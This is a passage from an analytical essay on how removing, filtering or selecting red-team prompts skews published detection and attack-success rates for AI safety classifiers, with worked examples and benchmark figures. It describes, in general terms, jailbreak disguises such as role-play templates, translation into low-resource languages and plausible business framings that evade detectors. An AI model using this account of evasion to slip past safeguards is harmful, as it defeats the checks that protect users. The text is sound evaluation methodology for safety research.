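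Releasing a larger share of the prompts does reduce the bias. If the curators put back 100 of the 200 removed prompts, chosen at random, the detector should flag about 50 of them. The released rate would fall to 770 out of 900, or 85.6%, and the bias would drop from 8 points to 3.6.

Meng's main application was the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. If polls had reached 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, a correlation of that size would have made them no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. Such a small correlation does so much damage because the electorate is so large. A red-team dataset is much smaller and usually includes most of its population, so it would take a larger correlation to do as much damage. But curators choose prompts for their content, which could easily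 produce a much larger correlation than voters' reluctance to talk to pollsters.

Nobody can calculate the correlation from the released data, because *S* is 1 for every prompt in it. Meng could calculate it only because the election result was known. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues could likewise compare surveys from 2021 with official records of how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share by 17 percentage points by May, and its effective sample size in April was below 10. A panel with about 1,000 responses per wave was only 4.2 points off by mid-May.

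Comparing detectors on the same released prompts cancels the bias only if each detector does worse on the removed prompts by the same amount. A second detector that flags 88% of the released prompts and 80% of the removed ones would score lower than the running example's detector on the public benchmark, 88% to 90%, but higher on the full set, 86.4% to 82%. The vaccine surveys had this problem too. In March 2021, the Facebook survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate agreed only weakly with the official ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.31, though that rose to 0.78 by May.

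### Worst cases can only look better

Removing examples can raise or lower an average, but it can't lower a minimum. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 rewordings of each prompt through a detector and reports the lowest detection rate for any prompt. If the detector flags 2 of the 20 versions of the hardest prompt, the worst case is 10%. Removing that prompt raises the reported figure to the rate for the next hardest, perhaps 45%. Removing any other prompt leaves it at 10%.

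The same reasoning applies when an evaluator counts a harmful goal as achieved if any attack on it succeeds. Say testers try several attacks on each of 100 goals and achieve 60. For 15 of those, curators later remove every attack that worked. The released attacks achieve only 45 of the 100 goals, so the rate falls from 60% to 45%. The rate would have stayed at 60% if the removed attacks had all failed, and no choice of attacks to remove could have raised it.

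Both results have conditions. The list of goals has to stay the same. If curators removed 20 goals that no attack had achieved, the rate would rise from 60 out of 100 to 60 out of 80, or 75%. If the worst case is the lowest average among several categories, the direction is certain only when curators remove whole categories, because removing part of a category can lower its average. If a detector flags four of ten catastrophic requests and curators remove three of those four, the rate for that category drops from 40% to one in seven, about 14%.

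The share of examples removed limits the error in an average but not in a worst case. Removing one prompt out of 1,000 can change the average by at most a tenth of a point, but in the rewording example it moved the minimum by 35 points. Meng's correlation applies only to averages. When someone asked at a 2016 conference how to define a similar measure for a population's maximum or minimum, Meng considered it an open problem.

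This matters for efforts to make benchmarks smaller and cheaper. *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026) presents a way to pick a subset of prompts that differ from one another. In its discussion of risks, the paper warns that rare edge cases are especially important in safety-critical evaluations, and that curators shouldn't discard them to get more even coverage. A subset could match the full benchmark's average exactly and still omit the one prompt that always succeeds as an attack.

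### Severity weights enlarge the error

Weighting by severity changes the size of the bias because it changes the removed examples' share of the total. In the running example, if each released prompt has a weight of 1 and each removed prompt has a weight of 10, the total weight is 800 + 2,000 = 2,800. If the detector flags half of the removed prompts, the flagged weight is 720 + 1,000 = 1,720, so the true severity-weighted rate is about 61%. The released prompts all have the same weight, so their severity-weighted rate is still 90%, and the bias grows from 8 percentage points to almost 29.

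The earlier formula still works with the removed prompts' share of the total weight in place of their share of the count. That share is now 2,000 out of 2,800, or about 71%, and multiplying it by the 40-point gap gives about 29 points. If the weights varied among the released prompts or among the removed ones, the two detection rates would also need to be weighted.

| Weight of each removed prompt | Their share of total weight | True rate if the detector flags 100 of 200 | True rate if it flags 196 of 200 |
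|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 82.0% | 91.6% |
| 10 | 71% | 61.4% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 96% | 51.5% | 97.7% |

The published rate is 90% in every row. As the weight increases, the true rate approaches the detector's rate on the removed prompts alone. Higher weights don't change the direction of the error. If the detector is good at catching the removed prompts, a severity-weighted rate computed from the released prompts understates its performance by more than the plain average does.

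A weight of 10 or 100 makes sense only if the removed prompts are more harmful than the rest. That is plausible when experts remove weapons prompts, but much less so when a privacy filter removes a conversation because it contains a phone number. If a dataset has lost examples for both reasons, each group needs its own weight, so the curators would have to record why they removed each example.

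## Are the removed examples harder or easier to detect?

If a detector flags a smaller share of the removed examples than of the released ones, its published detection rate is too high. The removed examples aren't necessarily harder to detect, even though they are supposed to be the worst ones, because an example can be bad in several ways. It can be severe, technical (with details that only a specialist would recognise), or evasive (good at getting past safeguards).

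The most harmful requests are often not the hardest to detect. A blunt request for nerve gas is easier to spot than a well-disguised request for a scam email, which would do much less harm. The 2025 benchmark by Mariaccia and colleagues includes a harm rating for each prompt and a separate record of whether the prompt uses a technique for evading safeguards.

Curators who remove examples for being too sensitive mostly remove severe or technically detailed ones, while teams that hold back attacks because they work remove evasive ones. Current evidence suggests that removing severe examples usually makes a detector look worse than it is, and that holding back evasive ones makes it look better. There is very little evidence about the effect of removing technically detailed examples.

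### Detection rates at four levels of severity

In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors on 988 harmful answers that annotators had sorted into four severity levels. With help from ethics specialists, the team wrote a separate scale for each of eleven topics. For weapons, level 1 includes news reports and safety advice, and level 2 includes general information that nobody could act on. Levels 3 and 4 cover detailed instructions, with level 3 for getting ordinary weapons illegally and level 4 for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

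To get answers at every level of severity, the team fine-tuned a language model to comply with harmful requests from public datasets. Other models then rewrote its answers to be more or less severe, and annotators kept the versions that fit the scale. As a check, at least three people rated each of 200 answers from the test set. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

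| Detector | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | All 988 answers | Without level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 8.5% | 39.7% | 73.4% | 65.6% | 52.6% | 48.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 58.6% | 52.7% |
| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% | 64.0% | 57.1% |
| MD-Judge | 17.2% | 62.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% | 72.3% | 65.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7% | 69.9% | 93.6% | 94.3% | 76.3% | 69.9% |
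| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% | 76.4% | 70.4% |
| BingoGuard | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% | 79.6% | 73.6% |

The rates for each level come from the paper. The last two columns combine them with the number of answers at each level (128, 302, 299 and 259). The resulting totals for all 988 answers differ from the published totals by up to 1.2 percentage points, and the paper doesn't explain why.

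Removing the level 4 answers, the most severe quarter of this test set, lowers all seven detectors' scores by 4.6 to 6.9 points, making them look less capable than they are.

The effect of removing the most severe answers depends on the milder answers that remain. Detection rates rise steeply from level 1 to level 3 and then flatten. Four of the seven detectors flagged a slightly smaller share of level 4 than of level 3. Llama Guard 2's drop of 7.8 points is borderline statistically significant, and the other three drops could easily be due to chance. In a dataset with only levels 3 and 4, removing level 4 would raise Llama Guard 2's detection rate from 69.8% to 73.4% and lower BingoGuard's from 95.9% to 95.2%. Yin and colleagues suspect that WildGuard does best at level 3 because its training data consisted mostly of severe examples.

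It is questionable whether level 1 belongs in the test. One level 1 answer responds to a question about targets for a mass shooting by condemning the idea and discussing prevention. A detector that lets this through is arguably right. Yin and colleagues left level 1 out when they trained BingoGuard to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, because including it hurt performance on other benchmarks, which may count such answers as safe. Even if the test set excluded level 1, removing level 4 would still lower every detector's score by about 3 to 5 points.

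Removing the mild answers has a larger effect in the opposite direction. Without level 1, GPT-4o's detection rate rises from 76.4% to 84.6%, and the other six detectors gain between 6.6 and 9.2 points. Level 1 has only half as many answers as level 4, but the detectors miss nearly all the level 1 answers. These detectors therefore score higher on a benchmark limited to clear-cut harm than on one that includes milder cases, even if the clear-cut benchmark contains plenty of weapons material.

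These results may not predict what happens when biologists or lawyers remove examples. The severity scale takes tone into account, so an answer that celebrates violence ranks higher than one that describes it neutrally. Excitement about illegal weapons is enough for level 4. For intellectual property, level 4 includes reproducing passages from a book without credit, which would not concern a biosecurity reviewer. Gleeful endorsement probably makes an answer easier to flag. A dry laboratory protocol could be far more dangerous and harder to detect, but the published results don't report these two kinds of answer separately.

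The detectors' confidence also tracks severity only loosely. The test set has 279 requests with more than one answer, so answers of different severity to the same request can be compared. A detector that tracked severity well would give the more severe answer a higher probability of being unsafe. Llama Guard 3 got the order wrong for 56 of the requests (20%), MD-Judge for 70 (25%) and BingoGuard for 80 (29%). In one case, a level 4 answer quoted a white-supremacist slogan and praised its power, and MD-Judge put the probability that it was unsafe at only 26%. So severe answers are easier to detect on average, but the detectors still miss some of them.

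### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Doctors call this problem spectrum bias. In 1978, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein pointed out that a study can misrepresent a diagnostic test if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin prefer the term "spectrum effect" because the test really does perform differently in different groups (*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, 2016). The figure from one group becomes misleading when someone applies it to another.

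The effect arises because many diseases vary by degree and every test has some error. Suppose a person has diabetes if their true fasting glucose is above a certain cut-off. A small measurement error can misclassify someone just above the cut-off but is unlikely to misclassify someone far above it. A study of people with advanced disease therefore finds a high sensitivity, or detection rate. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. Sensitivity was 85% in the population with many people near the cut-off and 98% in the one with few.

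The BingoGuard totals change for the same reason. Removing a severity level alters the mix of examples, so the overall score changes even though the detector performs the same on the remaining examples.

The effect can be large enough to matter to patients. In an invented example from the same article, a doctor reads two studies of a test for bacterial infection. The first compared 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 orthopaedic patients, and found a sensitivity of 97% and a false-positive rate of 3%. The second tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive rate of 8%. If one in ten of the doctor's own patients with symptoms is infected, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection based on the first study's figures, but only 50% based on the second's.

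The same tuberculosis test can have very different sensitivity in different groups of people. In *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025) modelled a cheap swab test that detects only people with a fairly large amount of bacteria in their airways. It would detect 33% of all cases in the general population, 55% of cases among people with a cough, and 68% among people who seek care for their symptoms. They argue that a test's true characteristic is the amount of disease it needs to react, while the percentage of cases it detects depends on who takes it.

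A laboratory study of police drug examiners varied severity by testing people on different doses of the same drug. According to *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*, the examiners were less accurate at identifying people who had taken lower doses than people who had taken higher ones. This was true of every drug tested at different doses.

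A red-team dataset without its severe examples resembles a clinic that sends its sickest tuberculosis patients elsewhere before evaluating a test. The clinic would underestimate the test's detection rate across all patients, because tuberculosis tends to become both more severe and easier to detect as it progresses. Kendall and colleagues cite an AI system for reading chest X-rays that detected 96% of patients with more bacteria in their sputum and 82% of those with less. The analogy is limited because attackers can word dangerous requests to look ordinary, so severe examples may not be easier to detect.

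### Plain requests about weapons

Good detectors easily flag plainly worded requests about weapons. Mariaccia and colleagues' benchmark includes 30 undisguised requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, taken mostly from general-purpose datasets. Seven of the twelve systems flagged all 30. Six were general-purpose language models, and the seventh was NeMo, a dedicated product that used GPT-3.5. Llama Guard 4 flagged 70%, Lakera 63.3% and LangKit 20%, while LLM Guard and Prompt Guard flagged none.

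Expert advice was the hardest category for the general-purpose models. GPT-4 flagged 30% of those requests and DeepSeek V3 flagged 3.3%. If a curator deleted the CBRN requests, GPT-4's average over the categories would fall from 84.8% to 83.3% and DeepSeek V3's from 75.4% to 72.9%, while Lakera's would rise from 66.5% to 66.8%. Removing CBRN, the most alarming category, would slightly understate the detection rates of most of the better detectors and slightly overstate those of a few of the others.

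Evidence on attack success rates points the same way. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) contains 179 requests about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. The researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write requests that would be useful only for causing harm. In their internal tests, many attacks that had seemed very effective on older benchmarks were much less effective at extracting this kind of information. Their announcement gives no success rates, so the size of the difference is unknown.

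The reason given is that older benchmarks contain many requests that models may reasonably answer. Some ask for medical advice or arguments in favour of extreme political views, which some developers allow. Others ask for things that have both good and bad uses. One asks for a program that automatically posts hate speech on social media. If an attacker deletes the word "hate", the request becomes harmless, but the program is still useful for the original purpose. An attack that rewrites requests can therefore score well without defeating any safeguard. This doesn't work for requests that have no innocent version.

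If a dataset loses its clearly harmful requests and keeps the ambiguous ones, attacks will succeed more often on what remains, and the published attack success rate will make the model look less safe than it is. However, *ClearHarm* tested whether models give harmful answers, and a detector might behave differently. A language model wrote the *ClearHarm* requests, so they probably don't read like questions from a working chemist.

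### Does technical content change the result?

A specialist can ask about one step of a dangerous process in the ordinary language of laboratory work. Flagging that request may require enough knowledge of chemistry or biology to connect the step to the dangerous process. Flagging the plain requests described above does not require that knowledge. A proper test would run detectors on sensitive questions written by experts and on the questions those experts were willing to publish, then compare the results.

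The closest published comparison concerns WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons knowledge. Li and colleagues gave the 122 biosecurity questions that they had withheld from it to two language models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, before and after unlearning. On the public biosecurity questions, where guessing would score 25%, the results were:

| Model | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
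| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 29.3% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 30.9% |

Li and colleagues found similar accuracy on the 122 private questions in all four cases. They concluded that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge. The experiment is unusually good for a question about missing data because the team had the removed examples and ran the same test on both sets.

The similar scores before unlearning are better evidence than the scores after it, because the unlearning method also removed a lot of harmless knowledge. Yi-34B's score on a general virology test fell from 56.6% to 27.7%, and Zephyr-7B's fell from 52.4% to 22.9%. A model that no longer knows introductory virology will do badly on both sets of questions, even if one set is harder.

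Even so, 122 questions are too few to detect a small difference. At an accuracy of about 70%, the 95% margin of error is roughly plus or minus 8 points. An 8-point gap would change the published score by only 0.6 points, because the removed questions are 7.4% of the 1,642 in the public and private biosecurity sets combined. But the gap would matter to anyone who wanted to know how the models did on the sensitive questions alone.

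The bigger limitation is that the test measures whether a model can answer a question, while a detector has to recognise that the question is dangerous. A model could answer virology questions well and still miss the purpose of a carefully worded request. Li and colleagues also note that their models may have memorised facts from the open-access papers on which many of the biology questions were based. The result covers only one field and two models from 2023. The 122 questions also aren't the most hazardous possible, because the team chose not to write about some areas of biology.

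Newer work provides useful prompts but not the missing comparison. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) used 180 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts from the FORTRESS dataset and generated another 200 across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. It tested general-purpose models rather than detectors, and assumed an attacker who is technically able but not an expert. Running the same pairs through detectors would be worthwhile, since the harmless versions would show whether a detector recognises danger or just reacts to scientific vocabulary. It wouldn't show how detectors handle questions from experts.

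Until someone runs that test, there is no good basis for assuming that technical examples are harder or easier to detect. A detector built on a strong general-purpose model may have the knowledge to recognize them, but a small classifier may miss them if it relies on alarming words that an expert doesn't need to use.

### Evasive examples

Whether an evasive prompt is hard to detect depends partly on which safeguard it was meant to evade. Many disguises are designed to get past a model's training to refuse, and a separate detector may find them suspicious. In Mariaccia and colleagues' results, eight of eleven systems flagged harmful requests in disguise at least as often as plain ones. LLM Guard flagged 79.9% of the disguised requests and 0.2% of the plain ones. (The column headings in the paper's summary table appear to have been swapped, because the column for disguised requests matches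 the category results for plain ones.)

Of 4,165 disguised harmful requests, 3,557 used well-known storytelling or role-play templates from public collections. Detectors such as LLM Guard specialise in recognising that kind of text, so removing the disguised requests would make LLM Guard look worse. It would make Mistral Large look better as a detector, because Mistral Large flagged 64.4% of the disguised requests and 87.0% of the plain ones.

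The results differ for new attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared detectors on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts placed harmful requests in a plausible setting, such as business or research. The table shows the share of prompts that five of the detectors classified correctly.

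| Detector | Public prompts | New prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | −57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | −45.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | −37.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | −9.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | −6.5 |

The rankings also changed among the nine detectors with published results for both sets. Qwen3Guard fell from first to fifth, Llama Guard 3 1B rose from sixth to first, and Granite Guardian 3.2 rose from eighth to second.

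These percentages are accuracies, so they include harmless prompts that a detector correctly let through. The public set has hundreds of harmless prompts and the new set has ten. The exact numbers are uncertain because the rows of the paper's dataset table add up to 1,545 prompts, but the total row lists 1,445. The table most likely includes 100 harmless prompts that Young didn't use in the test, since the numbers in another table match the lower total.

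On that assumption, we can estimate the detection rates. Qwen3Guard flagged 82.0% of the 935 harmful prompts, or about 767. It classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly, and at most ten of those 49 were harmless, so it flagged between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful new prompts. Its detection rate for harmful prompts was therefore between 29% and 36% on the new set and about 90% on the public one, so the harmless prompts do not explain the drop.

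The same calculation for Granite Guardian 3.2 gives a detection rate of about 50% on the public prompts and between 46% and 53% on the new ones, so there may have been no drop. Young treats a small drop as a sign that a detector generalises well. This interpretation is too favourable to Granite Guardian 3.2 and Llama Guard 3 1B, because both scored about as well as random guessing on the new prompts, and random guessing would show no drop either. Each also misclassified more than a third of harmless prompts.

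The large drops have several possible explanations. Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained it on the public prompts, some of which had been circulating since 2022. Or it may have learned the style of public benchmarks without seeing those exact prompts. Young acknowledges that the results can't distinguish between these explanations, and that the new prompts may favour kinds of attack their author expected to succeed. The small sample is a lesser problem, because the margin of error with 145 prompts is about 8 points, which is far smaller than Qwen3Guard's drop, though larger than Granite Guardian 3.2's.

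Some of the new prompts may be less harmful. One example in the paper is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access), which a security trainer could also ask. Young reports that annotators agreed almost perfectly on the labels, but a detector that lets this question through hasn't made an obvious mistake. Yin and colleagues' detectors also did badly on mild material, so part of the drop that Young attributes to clever wording could be due to the prompts being milder.

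Young's new prompts are an imperfect stand-in for removed examples when estimating bias. Curators usually remove examples from the same collection they release, so the removed and released examples tend to have the same writers and a similar style. In Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, every attack in the collection had succeeded, including those the team removed for their subject matter. The released and removed examples there probably differ much less in evasiveness than Young's new prompts differ from a set of public benchmarks.

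But outside developers can't train on withheld examples, just as they can't train on Young's new prompts. Once a dataset is public, detectors may improve more on the released examples than on the withheld ones. Even if both groups were equally hard to detect at release, the published detection rate could become too high over the following years. This could happen whatever the reason for withholding the examples, and a comparison made at release, like the one for WMDP, wouldn't reveal it.

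Sometimes a team withholds material because it evades detection. Young withheld the detailed templates for the new attacks to prevent misuse, and described the most effective ones only in general terms. Someone who rebuilt the test from public sources would have only the 1,300 older prompts. Qwen3Guard classifies 91.0% of those correctly, compared with 85.3% of all 1,445 prompts. Leaving out a tenth of the prompts makes the detector look almost 6 points more accurate and hides that it missed about two-thirds of the new attacks.

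## What happens when a classifier or language model chooses the test examples?

Curators who remove dangerous prompts by hand rarely know whether a detector would flag them. When a team uses a classifier to filter prompts instead, removal depends on something very close to the outcome being measured. A detector that makes the same mistakes as the filter then scores higher than it should.

Language models also write many test prompts, and some teams deliberately collect the examples that models handle badly. Collecting these failures lowers scores instead of raising them.

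### Filtering with a classifier

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who build or reuse red-team datasets. One participant ran existing conversations through OpenAI's moderation service to find adversarial prompts, then kept only those whose answers Llama Guard classified as harmful. Another used a classifier from an older project, Bot Adversarial Dialogue, to pick out offensive chatbot replies, and acknowledged inheriting that project's definition of toxicity.

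People have practical reasons for letting a classifier or language model choose test examples. The first participant found human evaluators hard to recruit, and a third participant had run a competition that produced more than two million chats.

The interviews don't show how common the practice is. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues write that "some" participants filtered this way and describe only these two. Fifteen of the 22 participants were PhD students and three worked in industry, so even an exact count would be weak evidence about commercial datasets.

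The first participant's moderation service drops any harmful prompt that it does not flag. Llama Guard, the participant's other filter, is meant to drop failed attacks, but it also drops successful ones when it misclassifies the harmful answer as safe. If someone later tested the same version of Llama Guard on the surviving answers, it would score 100%, because it had already classified all of them as harmful.

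### Why shared mistakes matter

Suppose a team has 1,000 harmful prompts. Classifier A flags 800 of them, and only those enter the test. The team then tests detector B, which would have performed like this on the full set:

| | A flags | A misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B flags | 760 | 60 | 820 |
| B misses | 40 | 140 | 180 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

B scores 760 out of 800, or 95%, but its true detection rate is 82%. The filter hid 140 of its 180 misses.

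The size of the error depends on how many misses the two models share. In every row of the next table, A misses 200 prompts and B misses 180, so B's true rate is 82%.

| Misses that A and B share | B's score on the filtered test | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.5% | −4.5 |
| 36 | 82.0% | 0 |
| 90 | 88.8% | +6.8 |
| 140 | 95.0% | +13.0 |
| 180 | 100.0% | +18.0 |

If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, A would miss 36 (20%) of the prompts that B misses, and the filter would not change B's score on average. Every eight prompts beyond those 36 that both models miss add one point to B's score.

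Filtering can also rank detectors incorrectly. A scores 100% on the test it selected and B scores 95%, although B is slightly better on the full set. A third detector that scores 90% on the full set, and whose mistakes are unrelated to A's, would score about 90% on the filtered test and rank last, despite being the best of the three.

Keeping a record of A's verdicts doesn't solve the problem unless the team also keeps at least a random sample of the prompts that A missed.

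The pool usually also contains harmless prompts, which can partly offset the error. Suppose A wrongly flags 40 harmless prompts, so they enter the test labelled as harmful, and B flags only ten of them. B's score falls to 770 out of 840, or about 92%. This is closer to the true figure, but only because the test counts 30 of B's correct decisions as errors.

### How much do real detectors overlap?

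Waibl and colleagues ran the detectors in BELLS-O on the same 1,100 harmful requests. For each pair among the five detectors with the highest detection rates, they published how many requests one caught and the other missed. Readers can use those counts to work out the effect of filtering the requests with Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the highest rate, flagging 1,044 requests and missing 56.

| Detector | Misses among all 1,100 | Misses shared with Qwen3Guard | Rate on all 1,100 | Rate on the 1,044 that Qwen3Guard flagged |
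|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 76 | 47 | 93.1% | 97.2% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 78 | 44 | 92.9% | 96.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73 | 33 | 93.4% | 96.2% |
| Ministral 3B | 77 | 31 | 93.0% | 95.6% |

If each detector's mistakes were unrelated to Qwen3Guard's, the two would share about four misses. The actual numbers are eight to twelve times as high, so filtering would raise the four scores by 2.6 to 4.1 points. The increase is modest only because Qwen3Guard misses so few requests.

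On the full set, the four detectors are statistically tied, with less than half a point between them. After filtering, the gap between best and worst would be 1.6 points, and the two dedicated classifiers, Granite Guardian and PolyGuard, would be ahead of the two general-purpose models. A buyer could easily mistake this lead for a real advantage.

None of the 56 requests that Qwen3Guard would remove concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 15 are hate speech. A weaker filter such as Llama Guard 4 would do more damage to the test set. It missed about 30% of all the requests, including about 23 of the 100 on these weapons.

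Using several classifiers only partly solves the problem. If the team in the invented example keeps every prompt that either A or B flags, the test has 860 prompts. A and B are now in the right order, at 93% and 95%, but both scores are still about 13 points too high because the test leaves out the 140 prompts that both models miss.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines shared mistakes among language models that judge which of two answers is better. Most of the judges were wrong in 319 comparisons from the RewardBench benchmark. Removing one group of judges with related errors corrected the majority in 104 of them. On UltraFeedback, another set of comparisons, it corrected 97 of 523 wrong majorities. The judges assessed quality, not harm, but a panel of safety classifiers could also fail because its members share mistakes.

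### When a language model writes the prompts

Developers train most language models to refuse harmful requests, which makes it hard to build a red-team dataset with them. Yin and colleagues had to fine-tune their own models because publicly available ones rarely produced harmful answers when asked. Waibl and colleagues used an uncensored version of a Mistral model to write requests and answers. They chose Claude Haiku 4.5 to rank the candidate requests partly because stricter models tend to refuse to rank them.

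A team that relied on a stricter model would probably miss some of the worst material. The problem is less severe for requests than for answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which isn't an uncensored model, wrote the ClearHarm requests.

Some prompts are missing because a model couldn't write them well enough. One part of BELLS-O disguises requests by translating them into languages for which models have little training data. Of the 720 translations, 74 (about a tenth) are missing because they failed a quality check even after five attempts. Waibl and colleagues point out that the disguise also works because models are weak in these languages. The missing prompts may therefore come from the languages that detectors handle worst.

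An uncensored model can fill most of the gaps, but its writing may favour related detectors. In an early run of BELLS-O, Ministral 3B, a small model from the company Mistral, flagged about 97% of the harmful requests and beat the other detectors by a wide margin. Waibl and colleagues found this suspicious because a Mistral model had written 380 of the 1,100 requests. When they used a model from outside the test to rephrase those 380, Ministral's detection rate fell to about 94%. That drop is about 33 requests, so its rate on those 380 alone fell by almost 9 percentage points.

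They attribute this to statistical patterns in generated text that a related model can detect. No other detector's score changed much, so it is unlikely that rephrasing simply made the requests harder. The case would be stronger if the scores of other Mistral-based detectors had also dropped.

Even after the rephrasing, most detectors did slightly better on synthetic requests, with the median gap of 2.8 points mentioned earlier. The four detectors in the Mistral family had gaps of between 1.2 and 4.9 points, which is not unusual. The comparison combines two very different groups, however, because the non-synthetic requests include ones the team wrote by hand and ones from public datasets. The detection rates for each group show that:

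- synthetic requests were easier than handwritten ones for 23 of 24 detectors, with a median gap of almost 9 points;
- synthetic requests were harder than those from public datasets for 17 of 24.

Subject matter explains some of the gap with handwritten requests. The synthetic group contains 70 requests on harm to minors, a category that most detectors handle well, while the handwritten group contains none. Even so, a benchmark made entirely of generated requests would probably give higher scores than one that people wrote from scratch. A benchmark assembled from public datasets might give even higher scores, perhaps because developers have trained on those datasets.

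The ranking step may have introduced another bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the best 40 of about 60 candidates in most categories, and people then picked 30 of those. Haiku was also one of the detectors being tested. It flagged 77.4% of the synthetic requests and 57.8% of the others, the largest gap of any detector. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second-largest gap, at 12.2 points.

Haiku had instructions to reject vague or trivial prompts and near duplicates, and clear prompts may be easier for any detector. But Waibl and colleagues say they can't rule out that Haiku favoured prompts that are easy for Claude models. If that selection effect accounts for the whole gap, it raised Haiku's overall detection rate by almost 7 points, from 57.8% to 64.6%. Running the Claude models on the rejected candidates would help settle the question.

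The harmful answers in BELLS-O are harder to check because the uncensored Mistral model generated all of them, leaving no human-written answers for comparison. Ministral 3B has the highest detection rate on this set, 96.1%, but its lead over the next four detectors is not statistically significant. It also wrongly flags 6.9% of the harmless answers, compared with 1.7% of the harmless requests. The same Mistral model wrote the harmless answers, so if Ministral reacts to that model's style, both its detection rate and its false-positive rate could be too high.

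### Keeping only the attacks that work

Some teams do the opposite and keep the examples that a safeguard handles badly. If the team in the invented example kept only the 200 prompts that A misses, A would score 0% and B would score 30%. B's published detection rate could be 95% or 30%, depending on whether the team kept the prompts A catches or the ones it misses. B's true rate is 82%.

Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, for example, contains only successful attacks. Li and colleagues' red teamers succeeded in 685 of the 960 combinations of HarmBench request and defended model. Their success rate ranged from 51.7% against the strongest of the four defences to 87.9% against the weakest. An attack counted as successful only if the red teamer, another person and GPT-4o all judged the answer harmful, so the dataset also omits any successful attack whose answer GPT-4o did not classify as harmful.

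The released conversations don't show that one defence held up much better than another, because the 275 failures are missing. Replaying each conversation against its original target would give an attack success rate close to 100%. The rate for a newer model could be much lower, but that wouldn't prove the model is safe. The red teamers adapted their messages to the replies they received and would presumably write different ones for a different model.

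The effect on a separate detector is less certain, since none of the four defences included one. Karne found that detectors catch fewer of the requests that models answer, which suggests that a collection of successful attacks would usually lower a detector's score.

Researchers often select failures for training, which is a sensible use of them. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) kept harmful requests that a model refused when plainly worded but answered when disguised. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. Before training, the attack success rate on such a set is 100% by construction. On the disguised ClearHarm requests that the team used for testing, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash before training was 67.8%.

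Yin and colleagues used a similar method to make BingoGuard's training data harder. They trained a first version of the detector, looked for generated answers that it appeared to misclassify as safe, and replaced easier answers with them. Some of these answers were harmless, so the team cancelled a substitution if two other detectors, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, also classified the answer as safe.

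This rule removes bad labels, but it also removes any harmful answer that all three detectors miss, so a dataset built to be difficult can lack the most difficult examples. The substitutions still raised the detector's average F1 score, which accounts for both detection and false alarms, from 82.1 to 84.1 on three public benchmarks. Yin and colleagues didn't use this method to build their test set, so it doesn't affect BingoGuard's results by severity.

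Hard examples can also distort false-positive rates. Irpan and colleagues tested whether their training made models refuse too much, using 191 harmless prompts that look harmful, drawn from two sets. After the more effective of their two training methods, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 75.5% of the prompts, averaged across the two sets. The researchers caution that the prompts don't represent what users normally ask, so this doesn't mean the model would refuse a quarter of ordinary requests.

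### What developers say about hard test sets

OpenAI gives a similar warning in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In the 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI said its models had become nearly perfect on the standard test for disallowed content. It also reported results on Production Benchmarks, a harder set it had introduced earlier with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI described the conversations in this set as "representative of production data".

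OpenAI was more careful in later cards. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it called the conversations representative of "challenging examples from production data". It had built the set around cases that its existing models didn't yet handle well, and it stated that error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) repeats the warning and puts challenging prompts and representative ones under separate headings, which is a sensible way to prevent confusion.

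The warning covers error rates, but comparisons between old and new models also need care. Suppose an update to A catches 100 of the 200 prompts that A originally missed but misses 40 of the 800 that it caught. The true detection rate rises from 80% to 86%, but on a test made only of the 200 prompts that A originally missed, it rises from 0% to 50%.

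## What does removing duplicates do to the estimate?

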